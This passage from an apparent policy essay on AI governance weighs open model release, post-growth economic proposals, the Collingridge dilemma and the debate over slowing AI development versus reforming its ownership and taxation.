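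Shevlane acknowledges that this leaves a great deal of power with the developer. He argues that governments or independent bodies should set the rules, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. That is a good answer if such bodies are independent. If they aren't, a downloadable model has the advantage that a minister can't order its developer to cut off an opposition newspaper. The best arrangement therefore depends on a country's institutions and on how much harm people could do with a copy of the model. An assistant that drafts letters to landlords is a much better candidate for free distribution than one that can attack computer networks.

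### Changing what the economy is for

Under the AI Act, the ultimate aim of AI should be to increase human wellbeing. O'Neill and colleagues argue that this is likely only if countries make wellbeing the aim of the whole economy. They propose legal limits on resource use, which might cap the energy that data centres consume or the computing that developers use. They also propose shorter working hours, limits on income and wealth, and citizens' assemblies to help decide AI policy.

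O'Neill and colleagues favour a job guarantee for people who lose their jobs, funded by AI's productivity gains. Governments would create work that markets undervalue, such as restoring the environment or supporting people with poor mental health. They worry that an unconditional income might leave people secure but without a purpose.

They also want AI to "satisfice", which means meeting several needs well enough instead of maximising one measure. An AI told to give everyone enough within environmental limits seems less likely to ruin the world than one told to maximise output. But a profit-seeking company could train a model this way too, so satisficing doesn't require a post-growth economy. A post-growth economy wouldn't guarantee it either, because developers would still have to turn "enough" into something they can measure and reward.

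Rivalry between countries is a more serious objection. If one country caps its computing and others don't, the others may gain an advantage in trade and weapons, and Dafoe would expect the cap not to last. O'Neill and colleagues want to govern AI as a global commons and develop it internationally, which would solve this problem if the great powers agreed. They don't explain why governments would agree to this when they can't agree on much smaller things.

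The other difficulty is time. No country has adopted the programme, and O'Neill and colleagues give no timetable. By their figures, the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months, which would make it more than a thousand times greater in six years, though they add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. Few countries have changed the purpose of their economies in that time without a war or a revolution.

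One of their more distant ideas also conflicts with their worry about concentrated power. They suggest that very capable AI might understand people's needs better than current institutions do, and help societies allocate resources by need instead of by price. Citizens would choose among the options it offered, but whoever ran the system could influence those options. It would look much like the governing machine that Dubarle imagined in 1948.

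Parts of the programme don't depend on the rest. Countries with growing economies could agree to cap computing, and a country could shorten the working week without giving up growth.

### What to do first

David Collingridge described the basic problem of timing, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has gained what Hughes called momentum and is hard to change.

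Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 million today and $10 million in five years, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it will be needed. Acting now costs $1 million. Waiting until the need is clear costs $3 million on average, plus any harm done in the meantime. If the chance is only 5 per cent, waiting costs $500,000 on average and may be the better choice. But harm done in the meantime can easily outweigh that saving, and if the harm could be catastrophic, even a small chance of it may justify acting early.

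Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could correct easily, and to look for signs that they had been wrong. He didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. By his test, audits and bans on sponsored advice are good early steps because they are fairly cheap, they produce information about harms, and a parliament can repeal them. Publishing the full files of a very capable model is a bad early step, because nobody can recall the copies.

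A reform can also become politically harder over time, as happened with Scotland's minimum price for alcohol. Sponsored advice from chatbots is still new, so a ban would threaten fewer jobs and less revenue now than in ten years.

Reforms of ownership fit Collingridge's advice less well, because they are hard to reverse and people don't yet know which kind of ownership would be best. But they may be the first reforms to become impossible if AI makes its present owners much richer.

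### Slow AI down, or reform society without slowing it?

Slowing AI development would give governments more time to make these changes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they move, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" also supports slowing down.

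Schneier's essay, by contrast, argues against pauses, bans on new data centres and government screening of advanced models, because they all treat AI's development as the problem and overlook the social system that directs it. It also argues that these measures would fail, because Chinese developers are giving away capable models regardless of what American companies do. It proposes instead to tax AI companies' profits and redistribute the money, and to make the companies pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they do.

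The essay is right that a slower AI industry would still have the same owners and the same reasons to manipulate people. Amodei's second step might even strengthen those owners. When competing companies agree to hold back their products, they usually break antitrust law, which the essay wants governments to enforce more strictly. A government could permit an agreement on safety, but it would have to prevent the companies from also using the agreement to keep prices high or newcomers out. Amodei's company is among the leaders, so it could benefit from an agreement that kept every company in its current position.

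But the essay underestimates how much time its reforms need. The Google search case took almost five years from the lawsuit to the remedy. At the rate O'Neill and colleagues give, AI would in that time progress to tasks nearly 400 times as difficult. A tax on profits might pass sooner, but companies with much more money and more persuasive AI would oppose it. Reform also does little about misalignment, one of the main reasons for wanting to slow AI development.

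The argument about China is strong against a pledge by a few American companies and weaker against an agreement between governments. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI after a summit in September, and that the American side also announced a channel for reporting incidents. These steps are still far from a shared limit on training that each side can check.

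Both sides could support the evaluators. Evaluators would help a government that wanted to slow AI decide when to do so, and would give a government that wanted only to reform the industry better evidence of what companies do to their users. Amodei and Altman have offered to admit evaluators voluntarily, but unless the law guarantees access, a company can shut them out when they find something embarrassing.
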